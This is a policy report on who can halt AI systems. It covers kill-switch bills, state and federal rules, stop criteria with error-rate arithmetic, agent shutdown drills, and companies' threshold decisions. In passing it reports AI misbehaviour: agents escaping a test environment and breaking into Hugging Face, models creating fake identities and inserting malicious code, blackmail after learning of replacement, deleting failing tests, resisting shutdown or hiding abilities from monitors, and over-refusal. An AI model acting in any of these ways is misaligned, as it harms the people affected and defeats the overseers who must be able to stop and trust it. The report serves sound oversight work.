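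Fewer governments check systems themselves before release. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing with regulators before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend services that break the rules. Much of that scrutiny concerns what a chatbot may say about politics, so it may be a poor guide to how a government would test whether a system can help with weapons. The EU is also phasing in assessments for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but in many cases the supplier can carry out the assessment itself.

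### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, consists almost entirely of duties to disclose. A large developer must publish its safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and give the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the incident presents an imminent threat (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The law leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, who can seek a civil penalty.

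No state official has the legal power to order a model off the market. The state could try to fine Calder if it published a framework that promised a halt and then ignored it, but could not fine Calder for failing to halt if the framework never promised to.

New York nearly enacted a stronger rule. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. A court could have enforced this ban.

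Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments, enacted in 2026, removed the ban and rewrote most of the bill on California's model. The final Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, gives no one the power to stop a release. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law, and sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

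California Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a similar bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly and completely. It too would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Developers have a fair complaint that the word "unreasonable" is vague. A company that misjudged a new kind of risk could have broken the law without knowing it, and cautious lawyers might have held back harmless models. Supporters can answer that courts routinely apply a standard of reasonable care to surgeons and car makers, and that vague words get clearer as cases accumulate. That answer works less well for catastrophes, because courts clarified car makers' duties through thousands of accidents, and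 these bills were meant to prevent the first catastrophe.

### Rules for the American government's own AI

One American rule makes stopping the default, and it applies to the federal government's own use of AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued it in a memorandum in April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI use is "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone gets a benefit. Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to these uses, including testing beforehand, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

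An agency that has not done a required test is in breach for as long as the system runs, even if no one has proved that the system is dangerous. Most company frameworks instead let a model keep running until someone shows that it has crossed a threshold.

The rule's weak point is the waiver, which lets an agency's own chief AI officer excuse a use from a minimum practice by explaining in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Agencies must report these waivers to the budget office and publish summaries. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the rule has ended the use of a tool, since an agency can drop a troublesome one without saying why.

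The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for American industry, put a broader stop criterion into its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. If a system presents unacceptable risks, the framework advises that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and the presence of catastrophic risks.

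The framework's stop criterion is wider than nearly every power in the statutes and bills because its last example covers catastrophic risks, which can be present for years without being imminent. The criterion is good advice, but the framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. It also calls for organisations to make someone responsible for deactivating a system that misbehaves, but does not specify who.

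### Kill switch bills in Congress

After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress started writing bills that would give someone the power to stop a model. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced with Republican support. The U.S. House recorded it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July.

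In the sponsor's text of 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event qualify:

- An AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
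- A system hides an ability, intention or action from the people or tools monitoring it.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, which means that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal. But the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary might restrict one feature of the coding assistant, but could completely shut down a model that was attacking hospitals.

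The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion might cover the incident that prompted the bill, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken out is no longer in one. But OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was "other structured testing", a term the bill doesn't define.

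The Secretary can order a shutdown without a judge's prior approval. Suppose that at noon on a Monday, the Secretary orders Calder to shut Tern down. Calder must do so as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and tell its customers. It has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and Tern stays off in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days of the request, the request is denied. Calder can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

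A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. For a company at that threshold, which earned about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine would be more than fourteen times daily revenue. For a company that earned $50 billion, it would be about a seventh of daily revenue.

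The bill also requires these companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, with fines of up to $2 million a day. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that no current law guarantees that companies building the most powerful models can stop them. But the draft definitions cover only companies that offer a system to others through a hosted service or something similar. They would exclude a model that a company kept for its own staff, and probably an open-weight model that people only download. The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and could widen them.

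A simpler proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, according to John Kennedy, a Republican senator. The developer would decide when to press it, and the government would have no power to order a stop. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block, and that Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause delay.

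Paul's question exposes a drafting problem, but Congress could fix it by limiting the duty to the largest models, as Lieu's bill does. More seriously, the bill would not help if the company didn't want to stop. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September.

None of these bills has become law. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported in late September that negotiators might not introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

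### California's emergency shutdown plan

California may act first. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed an executive order directing officials to work with outside experts and recommend changes to the law by mid-November. The order did not require any company to install a kill switch, though many headlines connected it with one.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out a plan whose main recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, set minimum safety standards for developers and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The shutdown power would be limited. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would use it when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Wiblin's *California has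 a solid plan to stop rogue AI* adds that the danger would have to be imminent. The order would stay in force while the company appealed. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the plan treats a complete shutdown as a last resort and acknowledges that officials would struggle to disable models already running on independent servers elsewhere.

Independent evaluators licensed by the state would provide the evidence, with full access to a company's staff and information. Companies would have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. In a dispute over the minimum standards, the company would have to show that it complied, and if it couldn't, a court could forbid further development until it could. That provision might restrain companies more in practice than the emergency power.

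Evaluators need some independence for these measures to work. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The plan therefore suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies.

The plan is not yet law. On 1 December, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on it and that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). But the new legislature meets only briefly on 7 December, then breaks until 4 January, when Xavier Becerra replaces Newsom as governor. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), Chris Micheli, an expert on the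 legislature, thought a special session in December unlikely. The decision will probably fall to Becerra, who has promised "real shutdown authority", though Wiblin notes that Becerra's list of priorities left out the cap on AI-driven research.

An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Newsom has suggested that a law passed in a special session could apply immediately, but Wiblin says it could not take effect until about three months after the session ended. Under the state constitution, Wiblin is right unless two-thirds of both houses vote to make the bill urgent. Companies could then sue, and Wiblin expects them to argue that the law restricts free speech, applies outside California, or lets the state shut down a business without due process.

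### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would put a judge in charge of any stop. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier companies, which could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind specified in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

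The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use, and the bill would override some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

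The figures come from California's Senate Bill 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess and describe. A high figure there reduces companies' paperwork. In Anthropic's draft, the same figures set the threshold below which no one may stop a model, and a model that seemed certain to kill 40 people would not meet it on deaths alone.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. He thought the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under current law. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, complained that Anthropic was offering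 to trade away state laws for transparency with little enforcement. He also quoted a more sympathetic reader, Charlie Bullock, who called the draft a pretty reasonable safety bill, though weaker than it should be by October. Bullock saw a respectable reason to limit the shutdown power, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse it.

Hashim's claim about current law has some support, because the federal government may already have used such a power. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that, according to Anthropic, access to two of its models stopped on 12 June because of US export controls and returned on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions. If that account is right, officials used a law that wasn't written for AI safety to keep two frontier models from customers. Anthropic's draft bill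 appears to require a judge's approval before officials could do this again.

Anthropic partly conceded. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft put only some of the company's ideas into legislative language. In the statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the section on state law to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported that the company would rewrite part of the text.

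Cimino said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model that has "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". This is a much better test than the draft's imminence standard, because evaluators can measure both what a model can do and how well its protections hold, as Calder's testers did. Imminence also depends on what an unknown attacker plans to do soon. If Anthropic means what Cimino wrote, it should replace the imminence standard as well as the section on state law.

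### Officials or judges

The table compares the main rules and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who can order a stop | What they must find | How fast | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | National authorities | A company is using a forbidden practice | The ban already applies; fines follow an investigation | No prominent case against a frontier developer |
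| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | No deadline | Apparently not |
| US memorandum on federal agencies | The agency that uses the system | A minimum practice is missing and nobody has waived it | Since April 2026, whenever a use fails to comply | Hard to tell from outside |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
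| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | As soon as practicable; an appeal to the Secretary doesn't pause the order | Not law |
| AI Emergency Button Act (bill) | The developer | Whatever the developer considers an emergency | Up to the developer | Not law |
| California's plan | State officials | Danger is imminent and the company isn't acting | Immediately; the order stands during appeals | Not law |
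| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent danger above the limits on deaths or damage | Evaluator reports within 72 hours; then up to the court | Not law |

Speed is the usual argument for letting officials act without a court. An AI agent can attack thousands of computers in the time it takes lawyers to draft a petition, and a court cannot recover weights once they have leaked. Officials who follow a company all year should also understand its models better than a judge who first meets them in an emergency. And a mistaken suspension usually does less harm than a mistaken release, if the danger is as bad as people fear. In one small example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT went offline in Italy and returned about four weeks later with changes.

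But officials with the power to act early may still delay. The US Federal Aviation Administration could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without a judge's approval, but it let the aircraft keep flying after a crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. It grounded the aircraft only after a second crash in March 2019, when most other countries had already done so.

In an urgent case, a federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side. Cases are slow when no statute provides a shortcut. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a November lawsuit that asks for a halt under existing law. That same month, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which had happened four months earlier.

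The best argument for involving judges is that an official can use a shutdown power for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about this because it refused the Department of War's demands earlier in the year. Fear of misuse could also reduce safety, because a company that expects punishment has a reason not to look hard for bad test results. A careless order would also harm customers. Gary Barlet, of the security firm Illumio, warned in ITPro's article that workflows built on a model could break overnight if officials used a kill switch too aggressively or without clear standards.

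The finding required to stop a model probably matters more than whether an official or a judge makes it. Before Calder added safeguards, its stronger model brought the yearly chance of an attack killing at least 1,000 people to 2 in 10,000, twice the company's own limit. No judge could call that danger imminent, so Anthropic's draft would not stop a release. California's officials would face the same requirement, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. All three powers are designed for a model that is already causing terrible harm or is about to, so they would let Calder sell this one.

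Only rules that don't depend on an emergency could cover this risk. New York's original ban might have applied if a court had found the risk unreasonable. The Commission could act if it tested the model and could justify a restriction as necessary. The minimum standards in California's plan might apply even though its shutdown power would not. So the loss of New York's ban probably mattered more than the argument over who should control a kill switch.

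For emergencies, a legislature could let an official suspend a model immediately for a short fixed period. The order would lapse unless a judge confirmed that the model had dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. American food regulators have roughly similar powers, since they can hold suspect food for up to 30 days on their own authority but usually need a court to seize it. This arrangement would address Bullock's worry better than the AI Kill Switch Act does and allow faster action than Anthropic's draft. It would also need a rule against repeated orders on the same evidence, because an administration that wanted to ruin a company could otherwise keep suspending its best model.

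## Stopping a system already in use

A hospital, bank or benefits office can usually switch off an AI system it runs the same day, without waiting for a new law. Deciding in advance what would justify doing so is harder, because every system in daily use makes some mistakes and somebody always relies on it. NIST advises organisations to stop using a system when its risks become unacceptable, but each organisation has to define "unacceptable" for itself.

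A workable stop criterion needs something the organisation can measure, such as the share of decisions that turn out wrong, and a limit on it. The organisation also has to name a person who may stop the system, arrange a fallback for doing the work in the meantime, and decide what conditions must be met before the system restarts. If a carmaker monitors its automatic braking but nobody in particular may disable it, a bad result leads to discussion while the system stays on. A hospital that uses AI to read scans and has a limit but no fallback will be tempted to ignore the limit, because patients still need their scans read.

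In May 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice about AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with other software. It told organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Harshil Parikh of the security firm Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, said the person who can stop an agent must be able to act "immediately, without a meeting".

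### Choosing a limit

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a week and tolerates an error rate of 2 per cent. Each week, experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of 400 of those claims again. If they find 17 or more errors, the head of claims must stop the system.

At the tolerated rate, the caseworkers should find 8 errors on average, but the count varies by chance. The limit of 17 leaves room for that variation. An office that stopped at 9 errors would halt an acceptable system in about 41 weeks out of 100.

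If errors occur independently, the probability of finding exactly *k* errors in 400 claims is:

P(*k*) = C(400, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(400 − *k*)

Here *p* is the true error rate, and C(400, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* claims out of 400. Adding up the probabilities of 17 or more errors gives the chance of a stop. With a true rate of 2 per cent, that chance is 0.34 per cent a week, or on average one false alarm in nearly six years. If the true rate rises to 5 per cent, the office has a 79 per cent chance of catching the rise in the first week and a 95 per cent chance within two.

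| Stop at | False alarms when the true rate is 2% | Chance of catching a true rate of 5% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| 13 errors | 6.2% of weeks, or about 3 a year | 96% |
| 15 errors | 1.6% of weeks, or about 1 every 14 months | 90% |
| 17 errors | 0.34% of weeks, or about 1 every 6 years | 79% |
| 20 errors | 0.02% of weeks, or about 1 every 90 years | 53% |

At a 5 per cent error rate, the system makes 300 more wrong decisions a week than the office tolerates. A limit of 13 would stop it sooner than a limit of 17 and spare about 70 people a wrong decision on average, but it would also cause about three more needless stops a year. If the system fails this badly once in five years, the office would be accepting 15 needless stops to prevent those 70 errors. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong decision means that a family can't pay its rent and caseworkers can easily cover for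 a few days. Raising the limit to 20 would nearly eliminate needless stops, but each real failure would produce about 180 more wrong decisions.

Moving the limit reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the office has to check more claims. With 800 checks a week and a limit of 28, false alarms would be about as rare as before, and the office would have a 98 per cent chance of catching a 5 per cent error rate in the first week.

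The calculation also assumes that the checkers are always right. Tired or hurried checkers could easily miss a fifth of the errors. A true rate of 5 per cent would then look like 4 per cent, and the chance of catching it in a week would fall from 79 to about 43 per cent.

An overall error rate can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose the system wrongly refuses half of all claims from people with a rare disability, who make up 2 per cent of claimants. The overall rate rises only to about 3 per cent, and the office has roughly a 10 per cent chance each week of noticing. The office would need to check claims from such groups separately and set an error limit for each group.

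Restarting requires a stricter limit. After engineers fix the system, staff can run it alongside their own work for a week without acting on its decisions, and check 400 of them. A system still wrong 5 per cent of the time would pass about once in five tries if the office required fewer than 17 errors, but only about once in 600 if it allowed no more than 8. With the stricter limit, however, a system with exactly the tolerated error rate would fail four times in ten.

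### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they monitor results while patients are still taking a drug. Each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. In the benefits office, a 0.34 per cent chance each week becomes about 16 per cent over a year. In a trial, a researcher who applies the usual 5 per cent test five times as the data come in has about a 14 per cent chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist.

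Statisticians therefore spread the permitted error across the planned looks at the data. Under one common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial with five looks can stop at the first only for a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. By the last look, the threshold is close to the usual one. Statisticians often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because mistakes in the two cases have very different consequences.

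A benefits office can't copy this directly, because a trial ends, while the office's AI system may run for years. With no final analysis to plan for, the office has to decide how many false alarms a year it will accept. But it can copy how trials assign the decision to stop. An independent committee sees the results as they arrive and recommends whether to stop, while the doctors and usually the sponsor don't see them.

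One such committee showed in 1989 why the choice of measurement matters. Doctors were prescribing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. In a trial, the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but by the final count 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. An office that measured only how quickly its system decided claims could similarly miss harm the system was causing.

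### Two systems that ran too long

Before the worst accident involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had asked it to halve its fleet. InsideEVs reported that the request followed an incident with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on. In the later accident, on the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision and tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

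Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. According to Luu's notes on a later investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, an engineer told colleagues at 3.45 a.m. that the car had driven on after the collision, and more than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting that discussed it. At a leadership meeting that began at 12.40 p.m., the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer refused to do so. Cruise had a written plan for handling incidents, but staff had abandoned it as "too manually intensive".

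The DMV could overrule Cruise's leaders, but it didn't yet know about the dragging. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) wrote that the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. Cruise's staff said they had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection. Cruise says the law firm found no proof that the staff meant to mislead regulators, although Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, got the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the company's leaders had decided to keep its cars on the road.

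The California DMV's suspension of Cruise took effect at once, and a request for a hearing would not have paused it. Cruise could resume driverless operations only after showing the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. It could still test cars with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). These terms amounted to a fairly complete stop criterion, but the DMV wrote them only after the accident.

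Australia took much longer to stop the Robodebt scheme, which used simple software without machine learning. From 2016, it compared benefit records with tax records and, when it had no better income data, spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and lawfully claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded repayment from people like this who owed nothing.

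Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not support this way of calculating debts. By early 2017 the complaints were in the national news, and officials acknowledged that about a fifth of the people who received a first letter owed nothing. That March, a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept the scheme going. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721 million.

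A weekly check of 400 debts against people's payslips would probably have exposed Robodebt within a month, but neither Cruise nor the Australian government needed a better estimate of an error rate to justify stopping. A car that drives off with someone underneath it is reason enough to stop similar cars until engineers understand why, and a ruling that a method is unlawful is reason enough to stop using it. An organisation should therefore list single events that trigger a stop, alongside its numerical limits. It should also let someone with no stake in the system's success order a stop. Cruise's leaders were busy defending the company's reputation that morning, and Australian ministers had counted on the scheme's savings.

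### What a shutdown has to reach

Suppose the benefits office's checkers find 19 errors one Friday, and the head of claims orders a stop. Blocking access prevents staff from giving the system new claims, but agents already running will carry on with the claims they have. They may also have started other agents to help. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that operators can't always see these other agents.

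The NCSC's interim advice on agentic AI, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August 2026, followed several incidents in which agents took actions nobody had approved. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest account of what it says about stopping a running agent. Organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, which may require cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending its process. An agent needs the model to choose its next step and the network to reach anything outside its own machine.

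The NCSC also tells organisations to identify red lines for an agent, and warns them not to rely on written instructions to enforce these. An agent may take an instruction too literally, or lose track of it during a long task. So the benefits office should give its agent an account that can't change claimants' bank details, rather than just telling it not to change them. The NCSC recommends a separate identity for each agent, with credentials that expire as soon as practicable, so that staff can lock out one agent without locking out others.

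Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already passed to another system. Some of Friday's payments may still be at the bank, where staff can cancel them, while others have already gone out. Connected services may also have acted on the system's decisions. If the housing department's software automatically ends rent support when a benefit stops, the office has to find those cases and reverse them before anyone gets an eviction notice. This is much easier with a complete log, which the Australian-led guidance says agents should not be able to alter.

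An organisation can find out whether its shutdown works by practising it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which staff order agents to stop and then check that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. The drill should include agents working as a team, because a test of one agent can miss what several can do together. ITPro reports that 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent. Kiteworks, which ran the survey, sells security software, so it has some interest in a worrying result.

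Whoever gets the alarm also needs a rule for doubtful cases. According to Gulf News, OpenAI gives staff who receive one of its most severe monitoring alerts half an hour to show that it is a false alarm, and says that otherwise a pause should follow. Stopping is then the default when people are unsure, whereas Cruise's cars kept driving while people argued.

### Why dependence makes stopping expensive

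The benefits office's fallback is its caseworkers. If each can decide 100 claims a week, the office needs 100 of them to replace the system. Suppose it kept 100 in the first year and then, because the system worked well, let 80 go. Stopping the system would now leave 8,000 claims undecided every week, and some of those claimants would run out of money. The head of claims might then reasonably keep the system running with a 5 per cent error rate, even though the office had called that rate intolerable and has not changed its limit.

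A partial fallback would help. The Australian-led guidance recommends designing systems to keep some functions when others fail. The office could let the system keep approving claims and send every refusal to a caseworker. If a fifth of claims end in refusal, caseworkers would get 2,000 a week, the most that 20 of them can handle. Some people would still get money they weren't entitled to, but that is easier to correct than a missed rent payment.

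An office can also lose access to an outside supplier's system without deciding to stop using it. In June 2026, American export controls interrupted access to two Anthropic models. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from American users, so it disabled the models for everyone. British customers got no warning. Darren Guccione, of the security company Keeper, told ITPro that smaller firms are especially exposed because many depend on the same few models. A second supplier is an obvious precaution, provided staff have tested the replacement on the same work.

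### An emergency switch or narrower controls

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted British ministers to have emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. He called the powers a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised critical national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The case for such a switch, whether a minister or a company holds it, is strongest when nobody understands what is happening. If several agents share accounts and one is deleting hospital records, staff may need hours to work out which one, while switching them all off is faster and requires no diagnosis.

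The government rejected the proposal. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (2026), an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, reports the government's reasons, which were that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them abroad. This is true, especially of open-weight models, but it shows only that the power would be limited. It might still be useful for a minister to stop a copy of a model that was attacking the power grid, even if other copies kept running.

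The executive himself makes a better argument, that a general shutdown could do more damage than the fault because a large organisation may run thousands of models and agents, tied into the same systems as everything else. He would rather revoke one agent's keys, or its access to one database, and leave the rest of the business running. He points to recent incidents in which agents reached live systems because people had set up the test environments incorrectly, and argues that no shutdown power would have prevented them. But a switch is meant to limit an incident after prevention has failed, and it could still have shortened these.

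Narrow controls also require organisations to know their own systems. Staff can't revoke an agent's access to a database if they don't know it has any, and the executive concedes that very few organisations know their systems well enough to contain a problem quickly. Until they do, they need the cruder switch as well.

An organisation can write both a partial and a full shutdown into one procedure. If an agent misbehaved at a benefits office, for example, the person on duty could revoke that agent's credentials at once. If the activity continued for another five minutes, they would disconnect every agent from the network, and caseworkers would take over the urgent claims. A minister's power to shut down a data centre is harder to use in stages, because the data centre that hosts a dangerous system may also host a hospital's patient records.

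## What companies did when a threshold was reached

A benefits office can count its system's mistakes every week, but a developer usually has to make decisions about a new model before anyone has counted any harm, and its tests may be inconclusive. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that reached the threshold for helping novices with chemical or biological weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters to block such help and tighter security around the model's weights. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, people who used Opus 4 in a test of bioweapons planning succeeded 2.5 times as often as people without it, a result just below the threshold.

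That result didn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it was too close for Anthropic to rule this out, so the company applied ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic still released Opus 4, with the extra safeguards, and kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

Anthropic could move quickly because it had written down what ASL-3 required before it had a model that might need it. The precaution also affected few customers, since few ask about nerve agents. However, The Decoder reports that some known tricks for getting round the model's refusals still worked. Anthropic also discovered during development that it had accidentally left out a set of training data designed to prevent certain harmful answers.

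### A restriction that no threshold required

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies would get its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it feared the model's hacking ability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that no AI company had restricted a new model in this way before. Soon after, OpenAI was also finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners.

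Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it restricted general release on its own judgement. The restriction lasted about two months. In June the company released a safer version, which Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. That version may well have been safe enough, but without a threshold, outsiders couldn't check whether the new safeguards met the standard that had justified the restriction.

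Some customers thought Anthropic had been too cautious. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by early September Anthropic had updated its models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and a model that refused requests too readily.

Limiting who could use a model also did not affect how it might behave in testing. Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later version of the model, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

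### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident, not a threshold, led to OpenAI's first training pause of the summer. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The attack was much larger and more severe than early reports suggested, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Researchers later discovered that agents had built their own message board, according to Axios. Independent researchers also found more incidents, which they said OpenAI had known about and kept quiet.

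OpenAI had not yet rated any model above High in cybersecurity, so its rule for Critical models didn't apply. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. But it had concentrated its internal monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, and it acknowledges that this left out some runs in which models used tools.

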